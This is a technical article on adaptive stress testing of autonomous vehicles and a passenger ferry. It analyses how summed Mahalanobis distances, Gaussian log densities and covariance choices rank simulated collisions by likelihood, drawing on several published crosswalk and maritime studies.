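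Summing distances has the opposite effect on small errors, penalizing them more than a Gaussian cost would. If a run has 100 steps at $M=0.1$, the distances add up to 10, but the Gaussian cost is only 0.5. In the crosswalk study, the tree-search solver left small sensor errors throughout its runs, and Koren and colleagues noted that these accumulated into a large penalty. Much of that penalty comes from the choice of step cost, because a Gaussian cost barely penalizes very small errors. The effect is greatest on steps where the pedestrian is otherwise holding course. If the acceleration alone already gives a distance of 3, an added error of 0.1 standard deviations raises the step's distance only to 3.002.

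A tester who has only the summed distance can still put limits on the Gaussian cost. Let $S=\sum M_t$ over $T$ steps. Then

$$\frac{S^2}{2T} \;\le\; \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{t} M_t^2 \;\le\; \frac{S^2}{2}.$$

The lower limit applies when all steps have the same distance, and the upper limit when a single step accounts for the whole sum. For $S=100$ and $T=50$, the Gaussian cost can be anywhere from 100 to 5,000. For two runs of 50 steps, the order by summed distance is certain to match the Gaussian order only if one sum is more than $\sqrt{50}$ (about seven) times the other. At smaller ratios the orders may still match, but the sums alone are not enough to tell.

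### Which distributions the unsquared costs would fit

Any step penalty $c$ is correct if the disturbances have a density proportional to $e^{-c}$. A tester who prefers an unsquared penalty could therefore defend it by arguing that real disturbances are not Gaussian.

A penalty of $M$ corresponds to a density proportional to $e^{-M}$. With one component, this is the Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak at the mean and heavier tails than a Gaussian. With $d$ components, it is still a proper distribution, but its covariance matrix is $(d+1)\Sigma$ rather than $\Sigma$. At the crosswalk, with six components per step, every standard deviation would be $\sqrt{7}$, or about 2.6, times the value the tester entered. The tester can correct this by multiplying $M$ by $\sqrt{7}$, which changes the size of the score but not the order of the runs.

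For a penalty of $\log(1+M)$, the density would have to be proportional to $1/(1+M)$. No such distribution exists over an unlimited range. Even with one component, the total out to a distance $r$ grows like $\log(1+r)$ without limit, so no constant can make the total probability equal 1. With more components the total grows faster, because the volume at each distance also grows. Limits on the disturbances, such as those in the tutorial, make the total finite. But with six components, most of the probability would then lie far out towards those limits, which is a strange model of ordinary walking and sensing.

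The logarithmic ranking can still be matched to a proper probability distribution. Multiplying every step cost by the same positive number $k$ preserves the order of all runs and changes the implied density to $(1+M)^{-k}$. This density is proper if $k$ is greater than the number of components, so with six components $k=7$ is enough, but the variances are finite only if $k$ exceeds 8. Ranking by summed $\log(1+M)$ therefore corresponds to assuming that extreme disturbances are far more common than under a Gaussian. That may be true for some sensors, but a tester would need data to support it, and the crosswalk study specifies a Gaussian.

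### Runs of different lengths

A run stops at the collision, so failing runs often differ in length. When their lengths differ, the term $TK$ no longer cancels, and including it creates a new problem.

With the variances in the toolbox, the determinant of the six-component covariance matrix is $10^{-7}$, and $K$ is −2.5. A negative $K$ means that a step exactly at the mean has a density above 1, so adding one multiplies the density of the run, here by about 13. Suppose failure C occurs after 30 steps with a Gaussian cost of 10, leaving out the constants, and failure D after 33 steps with a cost of 15. With the constants included, D is about 14 times denser than C because it has three extra steps.

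If the tester records the two position errors in centimetres instead of metres, both standard deviations become 100 times larger and $K$ rises to 6.7, so each additional step now lowers the density. C's density becomes about 70 billion times D's, although neither failure has changed.

The order depends on the units because C is a point in a space of 180 dimensions and D is a point in a space of 198. Their densities are per unit of volume in different dimensions, so they can't be compared directly, just as a length can't be compared with an area. True probabilities, such as those of a pilot choosing between a few commands, don't have this problem because they have no units.

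The simplest way to compare densities is to give all runs the same length. The failure region consists of full-length disturbance trajectories, and nothing that happens after a collision can undo it. The remaining disturbances can therefore take any value, and the mean, where $M=0$, has the highest density. Extending C and D to 50 steps with mean disturbances adds nothing to either sum, and the constants cancel. C is then about 150 times denser than D, whatever the units. Adding up $M^2/2$ until the crash and leaving out the constants therefore ranks failures correctly in the search for the most likely one, if disturbances after the crash are taken to stay at their mean.

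A separate difficulty is that the score depends on the length of a time step. In one of their 2021 case studies, Koren and colleagues ran the crosswalk scenario first as 10 steps of 0.5 seconds and then as 50 steps of 0.1 seconds. To carry a failure from the coarse version to the fine one, they repeated each disturbance five times. The pedestrian's acceleration over the five seconds is the same, but each distance is now counted five times. If $M=1$ at every step, the sum of $M$ rises from 10 to 50 and the Gaussian cost rises from 5 to 25.

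This happens because the finer model treats one half-second acceleration as five independent events. Independent accelerations partly cancel out, so with the same variance per step the finer model produces smaller changes in walking speed. To keep the same variation in speed over each half-second, the tester has to multiply the variance of each 0.1-second acceleration by five. The Gaussian cost then returns to 5. This correction does not work for the sum of unsquared distances, which comes to 22 instead of 10.

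A finer simulation makes every failure look less likely unless the scores are adjusted for the number of steps. When Koren and Kochenderfer halved the time step and doubled the maximum number of steps in 2020, they made this adjustment before comparing the scores.

### Why testers might still use the plain distance

Koren and colleagues did not compare their proxy with the squared form, so most of its advantages are a matter of inference.

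The plain distance needs only a mean and a covariance matrix, and the tester can ignore the constants. The squared distance is no harder to compute, since the toolbox calculates it first and then takes its square root to get the plain distance.

Because the Mahalanobis distance can't be negative, the best possible score is 0, which a run achieves only if every disturbance stays at its mean. Koren and Kochenderfer used this in an easy version of the crosswalk problem, where average behaviour leads to a collision and the optimal score is therefore known in advance. Raw log densities have no such fixed maximum. With the toolbox variances, each step with disturbances at their means would add about 2.5 to the score, so the solver could score higher by delaying the collision. Using $M^2/2$ without the constants in the log density would also avoid this problem, since its minimum is zero.

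The best reason for using the unsquared distance is probably that it makes training easier. An untrained solver tries many extreme disturbances. At the toolbox's limit, a single step subtracts 21.7 from the score under $M$ and 235 under $M^2/2$, so a few extreme steps could dominate the squared score and make the learning signal noisy. Fifty such steps would subtract 11,750, which is more than the fixed penalty of 10,000 in the original crosswalk study. A tester who switched to squared distances without raising that penalty could no longer rely on it alone to ensure that every failure scores higher than every safe run.

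A tester can keep this advantage and still rank the failures correctly by searching with $M$ and then rescoring every failure with $M^2/2$. Rescoring uses only the recorded disturbances, so it requires no further simulation, but it can't recover failures that the search missed. Training on summed distances penalizes ten small deviations as much as one large one with the same total, so the solver doesn't learn to prefer the small ones, even though the Gaussian gives them a much higher density.

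## What the crosswalk experiments found

Koren and colleagues ran the original crosswalk study with three starting arrangements. In the near arrangement, already described, the pedestrian starts 2 m from the middle of the car's lane. In the far arrangement, the pedestrian starts 4 m from it. The two-pedestrian arrangement adds a second pedestrian to the near one, who walks towards the first from 5 m away on the other side. All pedestrians walk at 1.4 m/s.

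The pedestrian's starting position determines how difficult it is for the solver to find a collision. Suppose the car starts 35 m away, as in the 2020 formulation, and never brakes. When it reaches the crosswalk, a far pedestrian who has kept the same speed and direction is about 40 cm past the middle of the lane, directly in front of the car. A near pedestrian is 2.4 m past the middle and out of the car's path. Average behaviour is therefore enough to cause a collision in the far set-up, but the near pedestrian has to slow down or turn to be hit.

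The table lists the scores of the collisions each solver found. A score is the negative of the summed $\log(1+M)$, so a collision with a score closer to zero counts as more likely.

| Set-up | Tree search | Tree search, sensor errors set to zero | Deep reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near pedestrian | −131 | −71 | −62 |
| Far pedestrian | −38 | −15 | −1.7 |
| Two pedestrians | −161 | −104 | −52 |

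Deep reinforcement learning scored better than tree search every time. In the near set-up, tree search almost stopped the pedestrian and then turned them sharply into the car, while deep reinforcement learning found a smoother path that needed less acceleration. Squared distances would probably favour the smoother path too.

Koren and colleagues also concluded that deep reinforcement learning needed less than 1% of the simulator steps that tree search did. Their figures support this for the near set-up (0.16%) and for two pedestrians (0.06%). In the far set-up, however, deep reinforcement learning used 800,000 steps, which is 43% of the 1.85 million that tree search used.

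### How small sensor errors added up

Much of the gap between the solvers comes from sensor errors. Tree search picks one random seed per step, as in the aviation work, and that seed determines all six components of the disturbance. To keep the sensor errors small, it would have to find a seed that gives both a useful acceleration and four errors near zero. The neural network sets the average of each component separately, so it can learn to leave the errors close to zero.

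With two pedestrians, a single seed sets twelve numbers, and tree search could not keep the pedestrian who was not hit from moving unnecessarily. That pedestrian held course for a while and then accelerated hard towards the far side of the road. In the network's solution, the same pedestrian turned slightly and then walked in a straight line, which incurred a very small penalty.

The sensor errors in the far set-up could have been small. If tree search had spread its penalty evenly over 100 steps, a score of −38 would mean a distance of 0.46 at every step, and the noise-free score of −15 would mean a distance of 0.16. Four sensor errors of about 0.22 standard deviations each would account for the difference. With the toolbox variances, a position error of that size is 7 cm.

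The nominal distribution has a standard deviation of 32 cm for these errors, so the simulated sensors in the tree-search run were already several times more accurate than is typical under that distribution. The score still penalized their remaining error because a run with no sensor error has the highest density, even though real sensors would almost never produce one.

Koren and colleagues calculated the noise-free scores by setting the errors to zero in the formula. These scores show how much the noise contributed to the original scores, but they don't establish that the car would still have hit the pedestrian without the noise.

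The scores are also a poor measure of whether a collision is rare. A disturbance drawn at random from the six-component Gaussian has an average distance of about 2.35 and lowers the score by about 1.19 on the logarithmic scale. A full run of 100 such disturbances would score about −119, worse than the network's collision in the near set-up, even though nothing unusual happens in it. The network's disturbances score well because the solver removed most of the ordinary variation and kept only what was needed to cause a crash.

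### One solver for many starting positions

Testers normally want to cover a range of starting positions. In 2019, Koren and Kochenderfer did this by varying the pedestrian's initial position and speed and the car's initial distance and speed. The car, for example, could start 26.25 to 43.75 m away, moving at 8.34 to 13.96 m/s. Because the step cost here is $M$, these scores can't be compared with the earlier ones.

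Their new solver was a recurrent neural network, which carries information forward from one step to the next, so it does not need access to the simulator's internal state. They trained one version on the whole range of starting conditions. For comparison, they divided the range into 32 bins and trained a separate network from the starting condition at the centre of each.

The network trained on the whole range found a collision with a summed distance of 100.99, compared with 114.19 for the best collision from the separate networks. The single network also converged after about 100 training iterations, while the separate networks were still improving after 500.

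Koren and Kochenderfer also compared these solvers with tree search and with the older type of network, which has no memory:

| Solver | Bins with a collision (of 32) | Average score | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree search | 21 | −192.92 | −145.80 |
| Separate networks without memory | 29 | −229.80 | −139.38 |
| Separate recurrent networks | 30 | −236.25 | −125.51 |
| Single recurrent network, tested at bin centres | 25 | −148.48 | −98.85 |
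| Single recurrent network, best start in each bin | 32 | −133.86 | −91.67 |

The paper does not explain why the best scores in its table differ from the 100.99 and 114.19 in its text. The single network scores best in both the table and the text.

Each average covers only the collisions that solver found, which makes the averages hard to compare. Tree search has a better average than the separate recurrent networks but found collisions in nine fewer bins. If it missed the bins where collisions are hardest to cause, leaving them out improved its average. The solver in the last row also had an advantage because it could choose the best starting point in each bin, while the others had to use the centre.

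The study drew starting conditions uniformly from the range, and the score covers only what happens after the start. A collision that needs an unusually fast car and a pedestrian in a specific position can therefore score well even if that combination is rare on real roads. To rank such failures by likelihood, a tester would have to add the log density of the starting conditions to the score.

### When the likelihood penalty gets in the way

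In 2020, Koren and Kochenderfer asked what happens without the extra penalty for ending a run far from the pedestrian, because a suitable measure of closeness to failure can be hard to construct for other systems.

Suppose every run without a collision loses 100,000 points. In one run, all disturbances stay at the mean, the pedestrian crosses safely and the score is −100,000. In another, the solver pushes the pedestrian to within 10 cm of the car, with a summed Mahalanobis distance of 60, and the score is −100,060. Because the near miss scores lower, the solver learns not to disturb the pedestrian. With a further penalty of 10,000 points for each metre between the pedestrian and the car at the end of the run, the near miss would score −101,060 and a safe run that ended with the pedestrian 3 m away would score −130,000, so the solver would learn to move the pedestrian closer to the car.

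Koren and Kochenderfer tested easy, medium and hard versions of the crosswalk scenario. The likelihood penalty steers the solver towards average behaviour, which leads to a collision in the easy version. Where average behaviour is safe, the penalty steers the solver away from failure.

Their remedy was Go-Explore, an algorithm that stores the situations it has reached, returns to promising ones and explores from there. Without the distance term, it found failures in scenarios that other reinforcement learning methods could not solve. Anyone who uses AST to rank failures faces a practical problem, because the part of the reward meant to favor likely failures can prevent the solver from finding any failure.

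They also used the *backward algorithm* to improve failures that other solvers had found. The algorithm trains a neural network from a point near the end of the failing run, then moves the starting point earlier in stages. The network can depart from the original run wherever this gives a better score.

In 2021, Koren and colleagues used the same backward algorithm to transfer failures from a low-fidelity simulator to a high-fidelity one. When the simulators differed in time-step length, ordinary deep reinforcement learning needed 44,800 steps in the high-fidelity simulator to find a collision. The backward algorithm needed 19,760, or 15,230 if it started from the network already trained in the low-fidelity simulator. When the high-fidelity simulator used a much more detailed model of the car's perception, deep reinforcement learning needed 135,000 steps and the backward algorithm needed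 6,330.

The backward algorithm's failures also had better scores in all four crosswalk comparisons. In the time-step study, the scores were −794.6 and −745.6, compared with −819.9 for ordinary training. But failures found sooner were not always likelier. When the simulators differed in numerical precision, the quickest variant took 2,840 steps and scored −815.8, while a slower one took 13,320 steps and scored −729.7.

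It is hard to say how much more likely the better failures are. The paper defines the reward as a log probability, but the experiments used the AST Toolbox, whose example reward for this scene is the plain distance. If the scores are log densities, the gap between −745.6 and −819.9 is a factor of about $e^{74}$ in likelihood. If they are summed distances, the gap is a 9% reduction in total distance.

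A score of −745.6 over a run of at most 50 steps implies extreme disturbances. The typical distance per step is about 6 if the score is a log density and about 15 if it is a summed distance, compared with 2.35 for an ordinary disturbance. The comparison measured how quickly each method reached a collision, so the solvers had little time to search for more likely collisions.

### Collisions that are not the car's fault

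Koren and colleagues blamed the pedestrian for the collisions in the near and two-pedestrian set-ups. A pedestrian turned into the car, so engineers could learn nothing from these collisions about improving the driving software. In the far set-up, they blamed the car for ignoring people who had not yet stepped off the kerb, and suggested making it watch for pedestrians beyond the edge of the road.

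The collision that exposed this fault also had by far the best score, −1.7. This is some evidence for the distance, since a car that hits people behaving normally has a serious defect, and such collisions will always score well. But it is one case, and Koren and colleagues chose the starting positions themselves.

The distance does not indicate who caused the crash. A pedestrian may need to change course only modestly to walk into a car that has already stopped. Koren and colleagues recognized that such crashes counted as failures because their definition of failure included every collision. They proposed counting only collisions for which the car was responsible, which requires a formal definition of responsibility.

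Corso, Du and colleagues (2019) used Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*. RSS is a set of driving rules that would prevent all collisions if everyone obeyed them. It uses two road users' speeds, response times and braking abilities to calculate the minimum safe distance between them. Once they are closer than that, each must respond in a prescribed way, and anyone who does not is responsible for a resulting crash.

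Under the modified reward, a collision counts as a failure only if the car broke these rules in more than a chosen fraction of the time steps. Corso and colleagues trained one solver with the original reward and another with the modified one, then drew 1,000 runs from each and kept those that ended in a collision.

With the original reward, the car was not at fault in the most common type of collision. In one example, it slowed down as the pedestrian approached, and the pedestrian walked into its side. With the RSS reward, the car drove improperly in every collision, and in most of them it did so for more than a quarter of the run. In one of these, sensor errors kept the car from stopping for a pedestrian who walked out in front of it.

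After this change, the distance still determines how the remaining failures are ranked. The results depend on the RSS settings, such as a response time of zero, which Corso and colleagues chose because their simulated car reacts without delay. They did not report the summed distances of the two sets of collisions, so it is unclear how much less likely the blameworthy ones were.

The same problem arises with a true log likelihood. In *Green Urban Mobility with Autonomous Electric Ferries*, Vatle, Eriksen and Mengshoel applied AST to the collision avoidance system of a small passenger ferry in Trondheim. The solver steered other vessels and added errors to the ferry's tracking of them, and the reward used log likelihoods. Most of the failures it found were vessels ramming the ferry while it was stationary. Vatle and colleagues then redefined failure to require that the ferry be moving.

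Some of the remaining collisions looked contrived. In one, a vessel heading almost due west turned south towards the ferry seven seconds before impact. Vatle and colleagues acknowledged that such behaviour is often irrational and compared it with earlier AST results for cars and pedestrians. They started from the highest-scoring failures and chose which ones to analyse partly by how realistic they looked.

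### Finding the same failure again

Corso and colleagues also looked at repetition. They simulated two cars, one behind the other, approaching a crosswalk with a pedestrian on each side. A failure occurred when the leading car came too close to a pedestrian or the cars came too close to each other. They used a tree-search solver to look for 25 failures.

With the original reward, all 25 failures were of one kind: the leading car stopped well before the crosswalk, and a pedestrian then moved too close to the car. The reward does not favor variety, so once the solver has found a high-scoring failure, small variations on it score almost as well and nothing directs the search toward other kinds.

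Corso and colleagues added a bonus for failures that differ from those already found. To measure how much two paths differed, they divided each into the same number of segments and averaged the distances between the centres of corresponding segments. With the same number of search iterations, the solver now returned 15 failures caused by a pedestrian, 4 in which the leading car failed to brake enough for a pedestrian, and 6 in which the second car followed too closely.

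A tester has to remove the bonus from the score before ranking the failures by likelihood, as with the guiding term in the 2020 formulation.

The solver returned one kind of failure 25 times because it was searching for high scores, so the counts do not show how common each kind would be in use. A count of failures in random runs would reflect their probabilities.

### Replacing the distance

In *Adaptive Failure Search Using Critical States from Domain Experts*, Du and Driggs-Campbell (2023) pointed out that the Mahalanobis distance does not suit a tester who chooses between commands such as "change lane" and "brake". They tested a driving program on a simulated three-lane motorway, where the solver gave each of the eight vehicles nearest the car one of five commands.

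The researchers rewarded the solver for reaching *critical states*, situations that people consider dangerous, instead of rewarding likelihood. They trained a neural network on situations that people had labeled as dangerous or safe. Where the network was unsure, the reward relied more on the gap to the vehicle ahead. They compared this reward with one based on the gap alone.

In one of two starting configurations, the median share of each failing run that RSS classed as unsafe rose from 21% to 32%. Identifying critical states from the driving program's own estimates of how much its next action mattered gave only a slight improvement. Du and Driggs-Campbell thus made the failures more informative about bad driving, but their reward does not measure how likely the other vehicles' behaviour is, so a failure with a high score could involve traffic that almost never occurs.

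In 2023, Du and Driggs-Campbell still described the Mahalanobis distance as a common proxy for probability, but more recent AST studies that use it are hard to find. *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) gives the log likelihood as the standard step reward. In earlier maritime work, a solver that adjusted another ship's movements at short, fixed intervals could produce jerky paths or steer constantly at the ship under test. To keep the simulated traffic plausible, the 2026 method has the solver choose waypoints that always lead towards the other ship's destination, and its reward discourages abrupt changes of course.

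### What the comparisons leave untested

The crosswalk studies mostly compared solvers on a shared score. When one solver reaches −100.99 and another −114.19, the first has minimized the summed distance better, which also proves that the second did not find the best-scoring failure. The comparison does not show that a failure with a summed distance of 101 would happen more often than one with 114, because it assumes that the score measures likelihood.

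None of the crosswalk studies compared the ranking with how often different failures occur, either on real roads or in runs drawn at random from the nominal distribution. Koren and colleagues wrote in 2021 that AST does not aim to estimate the total probability of failure. They warned that a tester who steers the search towards failures found in a simulator that needs little computation could miss other failures, and so badly underestimate that probability.

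In the ferry study, Vatle and colleagues recorded 4,035 failures in 50,000 simulated runs with one version of their method and 4,493 with the other, or about 8% and 9%. Because a solver was steering the other vessels towards collisions, these percentages measure how well the search worked, not how often the ferry would fail in service.

A basic check of the ranking would have been feasible in the crosswalk experiments. A tester could draw disturbances at random from the nominal Gaussian, sort the resulting collisions into kinds and see whether the kinds with smaller summed distances occur more often. The 491 million simulator steps reported for tree search in the near set-up would be enough for 4.9 million full-length random runs. In that many runs, a kind of collision with a probability of one in 100,000 would occur about 49 times, often enough to compare its frequency with that of more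 common kinds.

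## Choosing the mean and covariance

Random runs of that kind would compare the summed distance with the Gaussian the tester has chosen, but would not show whether that Gaussian resembles real pedestrians and sensors. Every distance depends on the Gaussian's mean $\boldsymbol{\mu}$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$, so a tester who changes them can change the ranking of the failures without rerunning the simulator.

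### Three numbers set by hand

The original crosswalk model has a zero mean and a diagonal $\Sigma$ built from three hand-set values: 0.01 for lateral acceleration, 0.1 for longitudinal acceleration and 0.1 for all four sensor errors. Koren and colleagues chose the acceleration values to encourage pedestrians to cross the street with some lateral movement. This is a reasonable way to get sensible-looking paths from a search, but the values are not measurements of how people walk. The sensor value covers two position errors in metres and two velocity errors in metres per second, and a real sensor is unlikely to have the same value for both.

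The paper does not make clear whether its values are standard deviations or variances, and the choice greatly changes the result. A lateral acceleration of 0.1 m/s² has $M=10$ if 0.01 is a standard deviation and $M=1$ if it is a variance. Its density relative to the density at the mean is about $2\times10^{-22}$ for $M=10$ and 0.61 for $M=1$.

The public code of the AST Toolbox treats the numbers as variances, with 0.1 for acceleration along $x$ and 0.01 for acceleration along $y$. In the crosswalk papers, the car drives along $x$ and the pedestrian crosses along $y$. If the toolbox uses the same axes, the smaller variance applies to the pedestrian speeding up and slowing down while crossing, and the larger one applies to swerving along the road. "Lateral" would then mean across the road, not sideways relative to the pedestrian's walking direction.

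Take three failures that each need one unusual disturbance. In one, the pedestrian swerves sideways at 0.1 m/s². In another, the pedestrian slows down at 0.4 m/s². In the last, the sensor misplaces the pedestrian by 0.6 m. The same three published numbers give three different rankings:

| How the tester reads the numbers | Swerve | Slowing | Sensor error | Order, nearest first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
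| Standard deviations, 0.01 on swerving | 10 | 4 | 6 | Slowing, sensor, swerve |
| Variances, 0.01 on swerving | 1.0 | 1.3 | 1.9 | Swerve, slowing, sensor |
| Variances, 0.01 on slowing | 0.3 | 4.0 | 1.9 | Swerve, sensor, slowing |

The ratio of two standard deviations decides which of two such failures comes first. A swerve of size $a$ ranks ahead of a sensor error of size $e$ when

$$\frac{a}{e} < \frac{\sigma_{\text{swerve}}}{\sigma_{\text{sensor}}} .$$

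Here $a/e$ is 0.17. The ratio on the right is 0.1 in the first row of the table, 0.32 in the second and 1 in the third, so the swerve moves from last place to first. A tester with no data on either quantity therefore decides whether the report to the engineers will start with swerving pedestrians or faulty sensors by choosing this ratio.

Multiplying $\Sigma$ by a positive constant divides every distance by the same factor, so the order of the failures stays the same, but how much likelier one failure looks than another changes. In the earlier example with distances of 2 and 3, the nearer failure had about 12 times the density. Doubling both standard deviations reduces the distances to 1 and 1.5, and the ratio falls to about 1.9.

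Some other parameters in a stress test can be mistaken for those of the nominal distribution. They only guide the search and should not be used to compute the distance, because they don't describe ordinary operation. Corso and colleagues had their solver sample accelerations uniformly between −1 and 1 and sensor noise uniformly between 0 and 1, then scored each disturbance by its Mahalanobis distance. With the toolbox variances, disturbances drawn from those ranges have an average $M^2$ of 50, compared with 6 for draws from the Gaussian itself. The neural-network solver of Koren and Kochenderfer has its own covariance matrix, which it adjusts during training and uses to choose disturbances to try.

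### What a zero mean assumes

With a mean of zero, the average pedestrian keeps the same speed and direction whatever the car does. Suppose recordings showed that people on a crossing decelerate at 0.4 m/s² on average when a car is close, with a standard deviation of 0.3 m/s². In one failure, the pedestrian keeps walking steadily, and in another, the pedestrian decelerates at 0.5 m/s² and is still in the lane when the car arrives.

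With a mean of zero, the steady walker is at distance 0 and the slowing walker is at 1.7. With the recorded mean, those distances become 1.3 and 0.3. The zero mean is also why the best-scoring crosswalk collision is one in which the pedestrian barely departed from a steady walk.

### Disturbances that move together

A diagonal $\Sigma$ states that no component of the disturbance carries information about any other. This is often false for sensors. Suppose one camera locates two pedestrians, and $\mathbf{x}$ contains its two position errors, in standard deviations. If someone has mounted the camera slightly askew, it misplaces both pedestrians in the same direction. Let the correlation between the errors be 0.9:

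$$\Sigma = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.9 \\ 0.9 & 1 \end{pmatrix} .$$

The long axis of the ellipse runs along the direction in which both errors grow together, with variance $1+0.9=1.9$. The short axis runs along the direction in which they grow apart, with variance $1-0.9=0.1$. The points (2, 2) and (2, −2) both have a squared length of 8, and each lies on one of these axes, so

$$M^2(2,2) = \frac{8}{1.9} = 4.2, \qquad M^2(2,-2) = \frac{8}{0.1} = 80 .$$

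The two failures have Mahalanobis distances of about 2.1 and 8.9. With a diagonal covariance matrix, both distances are 2.8, so a tester who leaves out the correlation would call the failures equally likely, although the density of the first is nearly $3\times10^{16}$ times that of the second.

Omitting the correlation can also reverse the order of two errors. With the diagonal matrix, a large error in only one position, (3, 0), is at a distance of 3 and ranks as the least likely of the three. With the correlation included, its distance is 6.9, but it ranks as more likely than (2, −2).

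Two friends crossing together also tend to speed up and slow down together, but for two pedestrians the toolbox builds a diagonal covariance matrix for all twelve components. It therefore gives the same distance when both hurry forward as when one hurries forward and the other pulls back equally hard.

Including the correlation makes some distances very sensitive to its value. The distance of (2, −2) is 8.9 when the correlation is 0.9, but 6.3 when it is 0.8 and 12.6 when it is 0.95. The distance of (2, 2) stays between 2.0 and 2.1 in all three cases. A tester can trust distances along the long axes of the ellipse much more than distances along the short ones, which depend on small variances that are hard to estimate.

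### Disturbances that persist

Summing a distance over time steps with a fixed mean treats the steps as independent. Engineers often assume independence over time for convenience. *A Complete Derivation Of The Association Log-Likelihood Distance For Multi-Object Tracking* (Altendorfer and Wirkert, 2015), for example, assumes it for both the accelerations of vehicles and the errors of the sensor tracking them. The assumption fits both poorly when steps are a tenth of a second apart. A person who is speeding up now is probably still speeding up a tenth of a second later, and a badly calibrated sensor repeats its error at every step.

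The simplest model of persistence makes each disturbance a fraction $\rho$ of the previous one plus an independent Gaussian change. If each $x_t$ has variance 1, the change has variance $1-\rho^2$, and the squared distance of a run of $T$ steps is

$$M^2 = x_1^2 + \sum_{t=2}^{T} \frac{(x_t - \rho\,x_{t-1})^2}{1-\rho^2} .$$

After the first step, a disturbance adds to the distance only to the extent that it differs from the forecast $\rho\,x_{t-1}$. With $\rho=0.9$, a disturbance that stays at +1 differs from the forecast by 0.1 at each later step, while one that alternates between +1 and −1 differs by 1.9.

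| Ten-step disturbance | $M^2$, independent steps | $M^2$, correlation 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Held at +1 | 10 | 1.5 |
| Alternating between +1 and −1 | 10 | 172 |
| One step in the middle at +3, the others at 0 | 9 | 86 |

If the covariance treats sensor errors as independent over time, an error of 3 standard deviations lasting a tenth of a second ranks as slightly more likely than an error of 1 standard deviation lasting a full second. The longer error ranks as far more likely if the covariance assumes that errors persist.

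Steady errors also do more harm than alternating ones. The car at the crosswalk filters its measurements with a tracker that moves its estimate 85% of the way to each new reading. Ignoring the tracker's small correction to velocity, this filter reduces an error in measured position by about a quarter if the error alternates in sign, but doesn't reduce a constant error at all. A score that treats errors as independent therefore puts too large a penalty on steady errors, which are more common than independence implies and more dangerous.

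The formula above lets a disturbance drift back towards the mean, which suits a pedestrian who speeds up for a second or two. Miscalibration needs a slightly different model, because a wrongly mounted camera stays wrong for the whole run. A tester can model it as one constant offset with variance 0.9 plus fresh noise at each step with variance 0.1. An error held at +1 then has $M^2=1.1$ whether it lasts 10 steps or 100, because the offset is a single unlikely event. For 100 steps, the drifting model gives 6.2, and treating the steps as independent gives 100.

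Persistence also makes $M^2$ much less dependent on step length. For a disturbance held at +1 for one second, halving the step from 0.10 to 0.05 seconds doubles $M^2$ if the steps are independent and their variance is unchanged. If the correlation is instead 0.9 over 0.10 seconds and $\sqrt{0.9}\approx0.95$ over 0.05 seconds, $M^2$ rises only from 1.47 to 1.50, because the extra readings add little new information.

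A tester can use the drifting model and still compute the score step by step. The mean at each step becomes $\rho$ times the previous disturbance, and the variance becomes $1-\rho^2$ times its usual value. The toolbox's reward function would have to store the previous disturbance, which it does not currently do.

### A covariance that changes with the situation

Koren and Kochenderfer write the step distance as $M(a, \mu_a, \Sigma_a \mid s)$, where $a$ is the disturbance and $s$ the current state, so both the mean and the covariance matrix can depend on the state. In a realistic sensor model the covariance would vary, since a camera locates a nearby pedestrian more precisely than a distant one. But their reward omits the $\log|\Sigma|$ term of the Gaussian log-likelihood, which cancels when likelihoods are compared only if $\Sigma$ is constant.

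Suppose position errors have a standard deviation of 1 m when the car is far from the pedestrian and 0.1 m when it is close. One failure needs an error of 2 m at long range, and another needs an error of 0.25 m at short range.

| | Error of 2 m, $\sigma=1$ m | Error of 0.25 m, $\sigma=0.1$ m |
|---|---|---|
| Distance $M$ | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| $\tfrac{1}{2}M^2$ | 2.0 | 3.1 |
| $\tfrac{1}{2}M^2+\tfrac{1}{2}\log\lvert\Sigma\rvert$ | 2.0 | 0.8 |
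| Density per metre | 0.054 | 0.175 |

The short-range error has about three times the density of the long-range error, even though its Mahalanobis distance is larger. Finding the most likely failure, as AST defines it, therefore requires including the determinant of the covariance.

Engineers who write tracking software met this problem earlier. A tracker follows several objects at once and must decide which object produced each new measurement. If it picks the object with the smallest Mahalanobis distance, an object whose position is very uncertain can "steal" a measurement from a better-known object much closer to it, because a large covariance matrix shrinks the distance. Altendorfer and Wirkert derive a replacement from the probability of the whole assignment:

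$$d^2 = M^2 + \log|\Sigma| + n\log 2\pi - 2\log P_D ,$$

where $n$ is the number of components in the measurement and $P_D$ is the probability that the sensor detects the object at all. Apart from the detection term, this is −2 times the Gaussian log density. *Multi-Object Tracking based on Imaging Radar 3D Object Detection* (2024) describes the same weakness and the same remedy for matching radar detections to objects.

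Altendorfer and Wirkert compared the Mahalanobis distance with a log-likelihood version that includes the determinant of the covariance matrix, using 100,000 simulated scenes per setting. With the uncertainties a tracker settles into after running for a while, the Mahalanobis distance assigned 79.3% of measurements correctly among 10 objects and 34.5% among 50. The log-likelihood version reached 81.9% and 40.5%. When the objects had covariance matrices of arbitrary shape, the two measures did about equally well, at 72.3% and 72.4% for 10 objects. Omitting the determinant is therefore an error, but its effect depends on the covariance matrices.

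The result applies only partly to failures. A tracker identifies which object's distribution makes a single measurement most probable, so it needs the density at that point. A tester usually needs the probability of all errors large enough to cause the crash. A long-range error of 2 m or more has a probability of 2.3%, and a short-range error of 0.25 m or more has a probability of 0.6%. If all such errors cause crashes, only the plain distance ranks the two crashes correctly. If each crash happens only when the error is within a centimetre of the stated value, the density gives the right order.

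### Estimating the matrix from recordings

The mean $\boldsymbol{\mu}$ and covariance $\Sigma$ can also be estimated from data instead of chosen by hand. *Adaptive Stress Testing of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems* could draw on a traffic model built from radar data, and *Autonomous Vehicle Risk Assessment* proposes learning the distribution of sensor noise from data before searching for likely failures. The sample mean and sample covariance matrix are the obvious estimates if there are enough recordings, but it is difficult to know how many are enough.

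A covariance matrix for $d$ components is symmetric, so it has $d(d+1)/2$ separate entries. That is 21 for one step at the crosswalk with one pedestrian, 78 with two pedestrians, and 180,300 for a whole trajectory of 600 numbers. With $d$ or fewer observations, the sample covariance matrix is always singular. It then has no inverse, and the tester can't compute the distance. A trajectory of 600 numbers therefore needs at least 601 recorded trajectories.

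Just above that minimum, the distance exists but is far too large. For Gaussian data and $n$ independent observations, and ignoring the smaller error in the mean, a new disturbance with true squared distance $M^2$ gets an average estimate of

$$\frac{n-1}{n-d-2}\;M^2 .$$

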